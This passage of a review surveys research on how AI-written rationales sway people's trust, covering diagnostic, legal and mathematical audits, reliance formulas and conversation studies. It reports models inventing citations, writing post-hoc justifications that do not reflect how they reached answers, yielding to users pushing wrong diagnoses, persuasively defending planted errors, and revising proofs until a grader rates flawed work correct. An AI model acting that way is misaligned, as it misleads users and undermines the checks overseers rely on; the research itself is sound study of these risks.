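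In one case, the model correctly suggested mucormycosis, a fungal infection, and its rationale scored five out of five. Three of the five readers had initially chosen another diagnosis, but all five then gave the right one. In another case, the patient had a tumour of the membrane around the lungs, but the model suggested a different cancer, synovial sarcoma. Its description of the mass was persuasive enough to score four out of five, and four of the five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis.

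GPT-5 was right 76% of the time and GPT-4o was right 27% of the time. They differed because GPT-5 worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images, while GPT-4o had to interpret the images itself. The GPT-5 rationales are therefore partly the radiologists' work, and they can repeat the radiologists' accurate observations even when the model draws the wrong conclusion from them.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied cited passages instead of written rationales. In their experiment, 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each, making 736 decisions. After answering alone, the physicians saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts before answering, and the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.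 The researchers told them to judge this support separately from whether they thought the answer was correct.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When physicians were initially wrong and CORA was right, they switched to CORA's answer 76.9% of the time if they thought at least one passage supported it and 34.0% of the time if they thought none did. When they were initially right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no passage supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did.

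Checking the sources seems to have protected physicians only when they found the support lacking. Kim and colleagues found that sources helped lay readers recover from wrong answers. The two results are compatible, since readers who check a source may find that it doesn't support the answer. A passage about the right disease or drug is dangerous when it appears to establish the answer but doesn't.

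The ratings cannot show why the physicians switched, however, because a physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have rated the passages more generously. The study also had no group that saw the answer without passages, or that simply reconsidered the question. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would pair right and wrong answers with supporting passages, contradicting passages, passages that only cover the same topic, or no passages.

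### Doctors and lay people

A good rationale for a wrong answer misleads some readers more than others. In Song's study, readers with more expertise had about half the odds of accepting an incorrect suggestion (odds ratio 0.54). *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison, with one experiment on 623 lay people and another on 153 primary care physicians.

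The lay people looked at 12 photographs of moles and decided whether each mole was melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or harmless. An image-recognition model classified ten of the photographs correctly and two incorrectly. Some participants saw only the model's classification and confidence. Others also saw a heatmap, similar images, or a rationale that GPT-4V generated afterward to explain the other model's classification.

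The AI's verdict raised people's accuracy by 8.6 points when it was right and lowered it by 14.6 when it was wrong. Adding a rationale increased those effects to 13.4 and 21.1 points, because people followed the AI more in both cases. Three dermatologists also scored the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the verdict was right, even poorly rated rationales helped lay people more than poorly rated heatmaps or similar images did.

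The rationales for wrong verdicts more often applied vague criteria to partly present features than cited invented signs, which were rare. In one case GPT-4V mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma and pointed out that its two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, so a reader who knows the basic rules might find this rationale more convincing than a reader who knows none. A specialist would know that harmless moles can also be asymmetrical.

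The physicians had a harder task, naming skin conditions from photographs, and got only 11.5% right at their first attempt without AI. They resisted wrong suggestions better than the lay people did. They also performed best when they saw only the prediction, according to HospiMedica's summary of the published version, *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026). The two experiments used different tasks and image models, so the contrast cannot be attributed to medical training alone. Still, together with the radiology results, it suggests that an effect measured in one group of readers may not hold for another.

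### How often the answer and the rationale are wrong together

Models usually write better rationales for right answers than for wrong ones. Kayser and colleagues found that correct advice and correct rationales were strongly correlated. In the step-by-step group of the radiology experiment, the rationale was correct for half of the right diagnoses and none of the wrong ones. For the standard reply, the published percentages imply correct rationales for 13 of 15 right diagnoses and 2 of 5 wrong ones.

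Chanda and colleagues provide a larger sample. Three physicians rated the passages for each of 192 questions, and the researchers took the majority view. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when at least one passage supported its answer and 65.8% of the time when none did. From these rates and the share of supported answers, we can work out all four combinations:

| | At least one supporting passage | No supporting passage |
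|---|---|---|
| **Answer right** | 143 questions (74.5%) | 25 questions (13.0%) |
| **Answer wrong** | 11 questions (5.7%) | 13 questions (6.8%) |

The accuracy of the rationale should correlate with the accuracy of the answer when the model reaches its answer through the reasons it gives. If GPT-4 misreads a scan, both the description and the diagnosis are likely to be wrong. The correlation is weaker when the rationale consists mainly of general knowledge, because a model can describe eczema accurately even when the photograph shows something else. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026) found that the rationales of two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, were often close to perfect in factual accuracy whether or not the diagnosis was right. The correlation may also be weaker when one model justifies another's answer, as GPT-4V did for the moles.

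The empty cell in the radiology experiment does not prove that step-by-step rationales never mislead in this way, because it could also result from how researchers scored the rationales. A wrong answer can have a correct rationale if they score only whether the rationale's statements are true, as in the used-car example, but not if they require its reasoning to establish the answer.

Experiments can overrepresent rare mismatches between answers and rationales. A fully crossed experiment combines right and wrong answers with correct and incorrect rationales, usually in equal numbers, so each combination makes up 25% of the cases. Only 5.7% of CORA's answers were both wrong and apparently supported. Kayser and colleagues let the sizes of the four combinations vary, but they chose X-rays so that high, middling and low rationale scores were about equally common, which also made their sample less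 like the model's normal output. Not every mismatch is rare, however. In the step-by-step group, right diagnoses came with incorrect rationales as often as with correct ones.

### From effects in each cell to a net effect

Like planting errors, using equal numbers of each combination makes rare ones common enough to study. But the average result of a crossed experiment doesn't predict what will happen in use. For that, each effect has to count in proportion to how often its combination occurs:

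net effect of showing rationales = sum over the four cells of (frequency of the cell × effect in the cell).

The effect in a cell is the accuracy of people who see the answer with its rationale minus that of people who see only the answer. The effects in the following illustration are invented. The equal frequencies are those of a fully crossed experiment, and the skewed ones are CORA's, with a supporting passage treated as a correct rationale.

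| Cell | Invented effect (points) | Equal frequency | Contribution | Skewed frequency | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | +6 | 25% | +1.5 | 74.5% | +4.5 |
| Confusing | −4 | 25% | −1.0 | 13.0% | −0.5 |
| Misleading | −10 | 25% | −2.5 | 5.7% | −0.6 |
| Revealing | +4 | 25% | +1.0 | 6.8% | +0.3 |
| **Net effect** | | | **−1.0** | | **+3.6** |

The same four effects make rationales slightly harmful in the crossed experiment but helpful at the skewed frequencies, where the contributions add up to 3.6 before rounding. With the frequencies of the step-by-step group, which had no misleading cases but many confusing ones, the gain would be 1.6 points. Deciding whether to show rationales in a particular product therefore requires both the effects and an audit of the model's output.

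The experiment with moles allows a simpler calculation using measured effects, though it separates only right verdicts from wrong ones. Compared with the verdict alone, adding a rationale raised lay people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the AI was wrong. With ten right verdicts to two wrong ones, accuracy rose by 2.9 points overall. With equal numbers of each, it would have fallen by about 0.9 points. The two effects cancel out when the AI is right about 58% of the time.

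These calculations, like the earlier ones for more accurate AIs, assume that people respond to each combination the same way no matter how common it is. A company would also need to know how often each combination occurs in its own users' cases, since a model's rationales for wrong answers may be more convincing on some kinds of question than on others.

The formula also counts every mistake equally, although a missed melanoma is usually worse than an unnecessary appointment. Multiplying each effect by the severity of the mistakes involved accounts for this. In the skewed illustration, rationales gain about 3.9 points on right answers and lose 0.3 on wrong ones. They would do more harm than good only if following a wrong answer were more than about 13 times as harmful as rejecting a right one, which is plausible for a cancer diagnosis.

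## Audits of how often generated rationales are wrong

Audits can provide the frequencies that the net-effect formula requires. In an audit, experts or automated judges grade a model's rationales, and nobody has to use them to make a decision. The results depend on the model, the questions, and what the graders count as a flaw.

### Right answers with flawed rationales

*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 with Vision, an early model that could read images, on 207 quiz questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model chose the right option 81.6% of the time, about as often as physicians who could not look anything up (77.8%). But physicians found errors in the rationales for 35.5% of its right answers. Most of these were mistakes about what the image showed.

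Later models do better on similar material. Hirano, Miki and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models*, had two radiologists rate responses to 92 questions from Japan's radiology board examination, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), without knowing which model wrote each response. Their median ratings were 2 and 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, 4 and 4.5 for o3, and 4 and 5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.855 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The ratings cover right and wrong answers together, so part of the improvement comes from the later models answering more questions correctly.

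Singh and Chandrasekhar (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, graded the rationales for right answers separately. GPT-5 answered 203 questions from an American examination for orthopaedic trainees, with a short rationale and one reference for each, and got 78.3% right. A single reviewer compared 44 of the right answers with the official explanations and gave 42 full marks for reasoning. But seven of the 44 cited a source that did not exist or did not support the claim. The share of right answers with a flawed rationale is 4.5% if the reference is not counted as part of the rationale, and at least 15.9% if it is. With only 44 answers, the true rate could be as high as about 15% even when references are not counted.

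For *MedEvo* (2026), two reviewers graded answers about medical images that an AI system had repaired using hints. The answer was right in 88.3% of cases, and the reasoning was grounded in the image in 78.5%. These percentages don't show exactly how often the two coincided, but they imply that between 11% and 24% of the right answers came with reasoning that was not grounded in the image. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) used an automated score to assess three models far smaller than GPT-5, with seven or eight billion parameters.

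| Model or output | What counted as a flaw | Right answers with a flaw | Agreement between graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with Vision (Jin and colleagues) | Error in the image description, medical knowledge or reasoning | 35.5% | Kappa 0.47 to 0.70, on 34 questions |
| GPT-5 (Singh and Chandrasekhar) | Reasoning below full marks | 4.5% | One reviewer |
| GPT-5 (Singh and Chandrasekhar) | Reference invented or not supporting the claim | 15.9% | One reviewer |
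| Repaired medical answers (*MedEvo*) | Reasoning not grounded in the image | 11% to 24% (calculated) | Kappa 0.70 |
| Three small models (*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*) | Automated score below 0.8 | 50% to 69% | Automated |

The rows use different rules and questions, so they don't measure progress from one model to the next. The results also depend on how lenient the standard is, since an editor can accept a rationale that isn't well argued. In *SafeMed-R1* (2026), physicians left 81% of a large set of generated medical rationales unedited, but 94% of the fully scored ones received only a 1 for the structure of the reasoning, while 92% received a 2 for terminology.

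The number of flaws found may also depend on the graders' own ability. Jin and colleagues assigned one physician to each of nine specialties, and the physicians who answered more questions correctly also found more flaws in the model's rationales for correct answers (rank correlation 0.92). Weaker graders may have missed some flaws, but some specialties may also have had more flawed rationales.

In mathematics the rationale is the proof. In *IMProofBench*, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) asked mathematicians to write research-level problems and grade models' solutions from 0 to 3. GPT-5.4 solved an estimated 49% of 62 problems completely. It scored 75% on follow-up questions with definite answers, which 40 problems had. A follow-up question may ask only for particular values of a formula, which a model can calculate without proving the formula. The difference between the two percentages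 is not the share of right answers with a faulty proof, because the percentages cover different sets of problems. Different graders gave a solution the same score 56.2% of the time and came within one point 89.6% of the time.

### Wrong answers with convincing rationales

Audits less often measure how many wrong answers come with a good rationale. In the orthopaedic audit, half of GPT-5's 44 wrong answers cited a real source that supported its claim, and the other half had invented or misrepresented references. Singh and Chandrasekhar report that a third of all references were unreliable, but they checked equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Weighting the results by how often GPT-5 was right lowers the figure to about 23%.

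Legal rationales can be about as thorough when the prediction is wrong as when it is right. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues had GPT-5.4 predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation of freedom of expression. Three senior law students compared its rationales in 22 cases with the Court's reasoning and rated from 1 to 5 how thoroughly the rationales covered each of four legal steps. The average rating was 4.27 when the prediction was right and 4.20 when it was wrong.

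The students' scores were usually within a point of one another, but their agreement beyond chance was only 0.09, partly because nearly all the scores were high. Such noisy ratings could hide a real relationship. GPT-5.4's predictions were also little better than always guessing a violation. The Court found a violation in 77% of the cases, and GPT-5.4 was right in 77% to 82%, depending on the prompt.

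A rationale may be reasonable given the information the model had and still support a wrong prediction. In a case against Turkey, GPT-5.4 leaned towards finding a restriction on a prisoner unlawful. The Court held that the restriction had a legal basis, partly because the parties did not dispute this, but the model had not received the parties' submissions.

Readers seem to get more warning of flawed rationales in puzzles, where the errors mostly accompany wrong answers. *Graphionale* (2026) reports an audit of 180 generated rationales, with agreement (kappa) of 0.94. Of the 60 rationales for wrong answers, 43% contained false or invented evidence and 17% left out a critical constraint. Such errors were almost absent from the 120 rationales for right answers, though 8% of those made claims about an image that nobody could reliably verify.

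Better models' errors may be harder to notice. In *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, Gemini 3 Pro answered 90.7% of multiple-choice questions correctly, and graders classified most of its errors as clinically reasonable. DeepSeek R1 answered 86.4% correctly, and its errors more often involved circular logic, overthinking or missing diagnoses. Similarly, the mathematicians who graded proofs found that a typical faulty proof contained a single false claim or convenient assumption, sometimes introduced as a "well-known result". Different models occasionally took the same shortcut, so a user who checked a proof with a second model might have been falsely reassured.

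### Why the rates vary

A model's results on one task are a poor guide to its results on another. Gemini 2.5 Pro received the best ratings in the Japanese radiology audit, but *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model* reports that two clinicians judged 54.1% of its 37 explanations of heart traces completely incorrect, as well as 57.5% of GPT-4o's 40. The models differed more in their share of fully correct explanations, which was 32.4% for Gemini and 5% for GPT-4o. The small models varied even more, with the automated score marking the rationales as flawed for 44.3% of Mistral-7B's right answers to school mathematics problems and 83.8% of Qwen-2.5-7B's right answers to questions that require knowledge from several sources. Qwen tended to write more, which gave it more opportunities to make a mistake.

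A different prompt can change the rationale without improving the answer. When Raina and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 an expert's description of the four legal steps, the average rating rose from 3.95 to 4.45, but accuracy fell from 82% to 77%, a difference of one case. A prompt that also makes rationales for wrong answers more thorough could increase the number that mislead users.

The same prompt can also produce different texts from one run to the next. *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (Le, 2026) had four older models explain 60 articles of Vietnamese law to lay readers, twice each. On a five-point scale, consistency between the two versions ranged from 3.49 for GPT-4o to 4.28 for Grok-1. The scale combines meaning, wording and length, so the scores don't show how often one version was right and the other wrong.

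If an audit finds flaws in 10% of rationales, the model may always fail on the same tenth of the questions, or it may fail on any question one time in ten. Asking again would expose many errors in the second case but none in the first. Singh and Chandrasekhar ran each question once, as did Hirano and colleagues, so their audits don't show which case applies.

Models get more answers wrong on harder cases, so more of their rationales defend wrong answers. GPT-5, which passed the orthopaedic examination, correctly diagnosed 30% of the deliberately hard cases in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), compared with 83% for radiologists. The newest models still make such errors when a case is built to confuse them. *Trick-or-Treat* (2026) paired synthetic clinical photographs with X-rays that did not match, and GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon described findings in the photographs that were not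 there. These examples show that the problem persists, but not how common it is in ordinary use.

Whether an error in the steps signals a wrong answer also depends on the task. *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited* (2025) compared medical calculations that use formulas with ones that use scoring rules. Arithmetic slips were common in the formula calculations but unrelated to wrong answers. In the scoring-rule calculations, flawed steps were associated with accuracy losses of more than 20%, and up to 44% for some rare errors. Rejecting every answer with a visible slip would therefore help users with scoring rules but hurt them with formulas.

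### Twelve ways to judge a rationale

A single grade doesn't show what is wrong with a text. Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, collected twelve attributes from earlier research and had people and language models score rationales on each. The last column shows GPT-4o's scores, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), for a rationale that only repeated an algebra question.

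| Attribute | What it measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Whether all steps and answers are right | 0.0 |
| Arithmetic accuracy | Whether the calculations are right | 0.0 |
| Completeness | Whether all necessary steps and evidence are there | 0.1 |
| Informativeness | Whether it adds relevant detail | 0.1 |
| Faithfulness | Whether the model's computation or the evidence supports it | 0.1 |
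| Plausibility | Whether it sounds right, true or not | 0.2 |
| Hallucination | Whether it avoids unsupported information | 1.0 |
| Repetition | Whether it avoids needless repetition | 1.0 |
| Self-consistency | Whether its steps agree with each other | 1.0 |
| Source consistency | Whether it agrees with the question or source | 1.0 |
| Grammar | Whether it is clear and well written | 1.0 |
| Conciseness | Whether it is as short as possible | 1.0 |

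The text is useless but gets a perfect score on half of the attributes. A rationale can also be correct but incomplete, like the one in the used-car example, which described the low mileage as an advantage but left out the prices of similar cars.

Li and colleagues then tested which attributes predict the responses people prefer. They used 1,367 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, and 80 from a standard test set. Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the best predictors. Faithfulness was among the top five in only one of eight analyses. People may prefer correct rationales partly because they sound right, so a company that selects texts by preference cannot be sure whether it is selecting for correctness or plausibility.

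Le's audit shows that an average score can conceal serious errors. Claude 3 Opus had the highest accuracy score of the four models, 4.71 out of 5, but law students also found the most errors in its explanations (196, compared with 89 for Grok-1). Initial agreement on the errors was good (kappa 0.72). The accuracy score included credit for general rules that the model explained well, while the error count included 41 misinterpretations of legal terms.

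### How reliable automated judges are

Experts are slow and expensive, so many audits use a language model as the judge. One of GPT-4o's mistakes shows the risk. The algebra question gave x + y = 4z and xy = 4z² and asked for x − y. Since

(x − y)² = (x + y)² − 4xy = 16z² − 16z² = 0,

the answer is zero. GPT-4o gave full marks for correctness and arithmetic to a solution that ended with 2z.

Automated judges are better at comparing models than at grading individual texts. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), an automated grader's average scores for 14 models correlated with human averages at 0.96 on basic competition problems and 0.93 on advanced ones, but the paper still recommends that humans check individual grades. One possible reason for the difference is that errors in individual grades largely cancel out in an average. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language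 Math Proofs* (2025), another grader scored 10.8% of proofs more than a point too high and 12.2% more than a point too low. It tended to reward polished structure and to treat fatal gaps as minor omissions.

In law, the three LLM judges that Raina and colleagues tested (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) agreed with each other more than the students did. Their thoroughness scores correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). But the students' scores were so noisy that even a perfect judge would probably have had a correlation of only about 0.5. This is a good reason not to rely on these LLM judges, although it doesn't show that the students were right where the LLMs disagreed with them.

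Reading the rationale can make an LLM worse at judging whether an answer is correct. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), a small model accepted more wrong answers after it saw the reasoning behind them, while a stronger model wrongly rejected some right answers.

A company could use an automated judge to filter out bad rationales before users see them. The judge would have to grade each rationale reliably, and filtering may also encourage errors that the judge cannot detect. In *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), a model revised its proofs using an automated grader's feedback. Some of the final proofs were still flawed, but the grader rated them largely or completely correct.

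### Whether the rationale reflects how the model got its answer

A rationale can be correct, complete and well written without being faithful. Li and colleagues' definition of faithfulness combines two different things, support from the model's computation and support from the evidence. A judge who sees only the text can assess whether the evidence supports the rationale, but not whether the model's computation does.

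Someone checking a fact only needs to know whether the statements in a rationale are true. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's system discriminates, or an applicant who wants to contest a refusal, needs to know whether the rationale gives the system's actual reasons. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical bank that tells a woman she would have received a loan with a higher income, a longer time in her job and a smaller request. This is true, but the bank omits that she would also have received the loan if she had been a man. She could check every statement in the explanation and still not learn her grounds for appeal. In another of the paper's examples, an explanation cites stable employment, which the model never used.

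Research from 2025 and 2026 generally finds that a model's written reasons are only loosely connected to its answer. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) reports that when researchers replaced the image in a medical question, models sometimes kept their answer and supported it with a contradictory description. The models apparently based their answers on the question's text and then wrote a visual justification.

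*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested two small models on worked solutions in which the reasoning and the final answer line could each be right or wrong. The models answered correctly 95% and 98.7% of the time when the reasoning was wrong but the answer line was right, compared with 40% and 35.3% when the reasoning was right but the answer line was wrong. They mostly copied the stated answer, regardless of what the reasoning implied. Larger models may behave differently, especially when they write the reasoning themselves.

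Errors in a reasoning trace may also have no effect on the answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that models did not use most of their erroneous steps to derive the final answer. Often they abandoned the mistaken line of reasoning, and sometimes they ignored the mistake and reached the right answer. An audit that counts every error in a trace will therefore overstate how often models relied on wrong steps.

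Users of many products cannot see the model's reasoning trace. When Raina and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, OpenAI's interface returned at most a summary of its reasoning. The summary was empty in 7% to 50% of cases, depending on the prompt, although the model used an average of about 1,700 to 3,500 tokens (word fragments) on hidden reasoning. Raina and colleagues considered the summaries too unreliable to score, so they graded only the rationale in the final answer.

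### Human-written rationales have errors too

An expert can explain why a model's answer is right but has no access to how the model produced it. A curated rationale for that answer is therefore always post-hoc, and substituting it for the model's own rationale would not improve faithfulness. Any advantage it has must lie in correctness, completeness or usefulness.

Experts also make mistakes, including in the material that auditors use as a standard. For *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the official answers to 612 medical examination questions. A second reviewer, told to defend the official answers, examined every objection and upheld 125. The upheld objections concerned ambiguous and outdated answers as well as wrong ones. The 20% rate is not typical of such examinations, because most were questions that leading models disagreed about or that all twelve tested models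 had missed. Clinicians have not yet reviewed the objections, and the audit did not cover rationales. But a grader who trusts a faulty official answer will mark a sound rationale as wrong.

Grading human-written and generated rationales under the same rules would avoid treating one kind as the standard for the other. Jin and colleagues left physicians' rationales for a later study, and Hirano and colleagues, Singh and Chandrasekhar, and Raina and colleagues graded only what the models wrote. The panel of thoracic surgeons described earlier compared both kinds, but it judged which explanation was better and did not count the errors in each. The orthopaedic audit used the official explanations as its standard, so they would have received full marks even for any mistakes they contained.

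## Studies of conversations over several turns

An audit grades a text that is the same for every reader. In a conversation, what the model writes depends partly on each user's messages, so two people who get the same answer can read different rationales for it. For example, a user who asks where a figure comes from may get an explanation that a user who accepts the figure doesn't see.

### What a reply can change

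Users who can reply choose which part of an answer the model explains. Asking about a step they doubt may make checking easier than reading a fixed text, but they can also spend the whole conversation on other steps and miss the wrong one. The first message may affect how much they ask. Kim and colleagues found that people wrote down fewer follow-up questions when a wrong answer came with a rationale.

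If the user objects, the model may correct itself, hold its ground or give way. The value of objecting depends on how well the model tells good objections from bad ones:

final AI accuracy = a − a × r × g + (1 − a) × w × c.

Here a is the share of answers that are right at first, and r and w are the shares of right and wrong answers that users object to. After an objection, the model abandons a right answer with probability g and replaces a wrong one with the right one with probability c. Suppose a is 80%, and users object to 10% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If g and c are both 50%, the model loses four percentage points of accuracy and gains four, so the objections don't change accuracy on average. If the model instead abandons a fifth of the right answers that users object to and corrects four fifths of the wrong ones, accuracy rises to 84.8%.

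A helpful exchange early in a conversation could make a user less inclined to check later responses, and an obvious early mistake could make them more inclined to check.

### Where curated replies would come from

Nobody can script a whole open conversation in advance. If each user message could take ten forms that need different replies, three messages would lead to 1,000 possible conversations. A curated alternative therefore needs a person who types the replies, a person who edits the model's drafts before the user sees them, or a library of prepared replies. The tutors who supervised LearnLM in the British trial edited its drafts live. Typing and editing may cause a delay that users notice. A library is fast but may not contain what the user asks for.

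He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested something close to a library of explanations. Their 306 participants decided whether loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. Some could explore explanations of the prediction on a dashboard. Others picked questions in a chat, such as what minimum change to the applicant's profile would reverse the prediction, and five standard explanation methods supplied the replies. Another version used language models to let users type freely and to turn the methods' results into fluent text.

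People understood the system somewhat better and trusted it more with the chat than with the dashboard. But both led to clear overreliance, which the language models made worse. He et al. suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do.

The language models' explanations were based on the results of explanation methods, not made up, so the extra overreliance probably came from the fluent wording or the freer conversation. If so, a library of plain replies could be safer than generated text, even when both contain the same facts. However, the experiment compared interfaces and does not show what happens when the explanations are wrong.

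### When the model asks first

Assistants increasingly ask about a user's preferences before answering. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how these questions affect the way people check the answer. Each of the 180 participants made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip, with an assistant's recommendations. Half first answered two clarifying questions per decision.

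Each participant received one response that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one. In the smart-lock scenario, for example, the lock had to be working within a week. If a participant told the assistant that they would install it themselves, a flawed response might respect this preference but recommend a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No clarifying questions | Two clarifying questions |
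|---|---|---|
| **Correct responses accepted unchanged** | 61% | 76% |
| **Flawed responses accepted unchanged** | 39% | 52% |
| **Average time spent reviewing a response** | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

The questions raised acceptance of correct and flawed responses by similar amounts. The acceptance rates give a d′ of about 0.56 without questions and 0.66 with them, so the questions hardly improved people's ability to tell correct responses from flawed ones. Some of the extra acceptance of correct responses was reasonable, because those responses matched what participants had said they wanted, whereas without questions the system picked a preference at random.

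People who answered questions accepted 60% of flawed responses when the mistake concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it concerned another topic. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people may feel a topic is settled once they have discussed it, or that a paragraph reflecting their own preference may look well considered. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups.

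The flawed paragraphs reported their sources accurately, so they resembled the true but incomplete used-car rationale. The researchers chose this kind of mistake after a pilot in which 21 people each saw one response that broke a requirement and one that contradicted its source. Six people found the broken requirement, and only one found the factual error. Audits find many factual errors in generated rationales, and users may miss these errors even more often than they missed the mistakes in this study.

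The study also shows the limits of a library of prewritten text. The researchers prepared 72 paragraphs, enough to cover two possible preferences on each of three topics in six scenarios. Participants then wrote 254 requests for changes or further information, and the assistant answered none of them. The experiment therefore covers only the start of a conversation, up to the user's reply to the recommendation.

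### When users can question the answer

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gave 199 people six factual questions with four options each, such as which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. For each question, a working chatbot based on GPT-4.1 first showed its answer with a short text and links, and users could then reply. The chatbot's first answer was right for three questions and wrong for three.

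The researchers had generated these first answers beforehand and trimmed them so that right and wrong ones looked alike. Participants could then question the live chatbot, which had web search, or consult any other online source. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

Whether people checked an answer depended more on their habits than on the answer. Of the participants, 82 used ordinary websites on all six questions and 63 used them on none. People were no more likely to message the chatbot or look elsewhere when its answer was wrong. This suggests that readers saw little in the wrong answers or their supporting texts to make them suspicious.

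People who trusted chatbots more were more likely to send the chatbot messages and less likely to visit other sources, so asking it a question was not necessarily a sign of doubt. Those who sent more messages were more accurate overall (p = .006), but the link was not significant for right or wrong first answers taken separately. Participants chose whether to ask, so the result does not show that asking made them more accurate.

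The experiment randomly assigned half of the participants to a warm version of the chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis but gave the same facts. When the chatbot was wrong, these participants had about two times higher odds of choosing its answer than the other participants (p = .03). Their accuracy was not significantly lower, perhaps because some people who rejected the chatbot's wrong option picked another wrong one. The tone of a rationale can thus increase overreliance even if its content stays the same.

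Yazan and colleagues also tested whether a right or wrong answer to the first question affected how often people later agreed with the chatbot or answered correctly, and found no reliable effect. This is a weak test of whether early turns shape trust. Participants were not told whether answers were right, so someone who had accepted a wrong one would have had no reason to become more cautious. Each question also concerned a new subject, and an early mistake may matter more within a single conversation.

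### When the model holds its ground or gives way

Some users notice a mistake and object to it, then accept it after the model defends it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, observed this among 77 participants from two universities. The participants ranked items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised an article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to include errors in all three tasks and to defend them with plausible reasons if users asked.

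The researchers recorded clicks, scrolling and typing, and used a clustering program to look for patterns associated with overreliance. People who relied heavily on GPT-4 often copied long passages without editing them, while those who relied on it less tended to read the task first or change what they had pasted. In the moon task, one person who relied on it less asked GPT-4 about conditions on the moon, then ranked the items without asking it for a ranking.

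In one pattern, nine participants in the ranking task paused and typed a question to GPT-4 but still showed high overreliance. Their questions included "But there is no air on the moon?" One participant described arguing with GPT-4 about the ranking and wrote that "it convinced me". The persuasion account predicts this result, because users have a chance to check the answer but consult only the model that made the mistake.

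The patterns are correlations from small groups, and the 15-minute limit per task may have encouraged copying. GPT-4 was also instructed not to back down, so the study cannot show how often a model would persist in an error without that instruction. No participant worked with an error-free version, which leaves open whether the same habits would have helped people whose assistant was right.

A model that gives way too easily causes the opposite problem. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) had six models diagnose simulated patients based on 1,273 questions from a medical examination. GPT-4o-mini played the patients over three rounds of conversation. It described the case neutrally in one version, while in the other it favoured a wrong diagnosis throughout and stressed the symptoms that fitted it.

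| Model | Accuracy with a neutral patient | Accuracy with a patient who favours a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% |

These models are old, and the stronger ones lost much less accuracy than the weaker ones, so current models may lose less. The patients' selective emphasis also changed how the evidence came across, so the drop does not measure only the effect of pressure. The drop is still stronger evidence than the finding by Zuo and colleagues that more than a third of each model's errors matched the patient's preferred diagnosis, because with three wrong options per question, a third would match by chance.

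Accuracy rose by roughly 10 to 39 points for most models when a separate model, o1-mini, read the conversation and made the diagnosis. Part of this gain may come from o1-mini's greater ability. In a product that worked this way, one model would talk to the patient and another would make the diagnosis. Any reasons the first model gave during the conversation would support its own impressions, and the final diagnosis might contradict them.

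The rates g and c in the formula remain unknown for ordinary users and current models. Liu, Zhou and colleagues fixed the model's response to objections, while Zuo and colleagues fixed the patient's behaviour and included no human users.

### A copilot during the consultation

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested a commercial assistant that listened to consultations and displayed possible diagnoses with brief rationales, along with suggested questions and physical examinations. Thirteen family doctors in the Madrid region each conducted 20 voice consultations with virtual patients played by GPT-4o. The doctors saw the assistant's output in 140 consultations, chosen at random. In the other 120, they had no aids, but the assistant ran unseen in the background.

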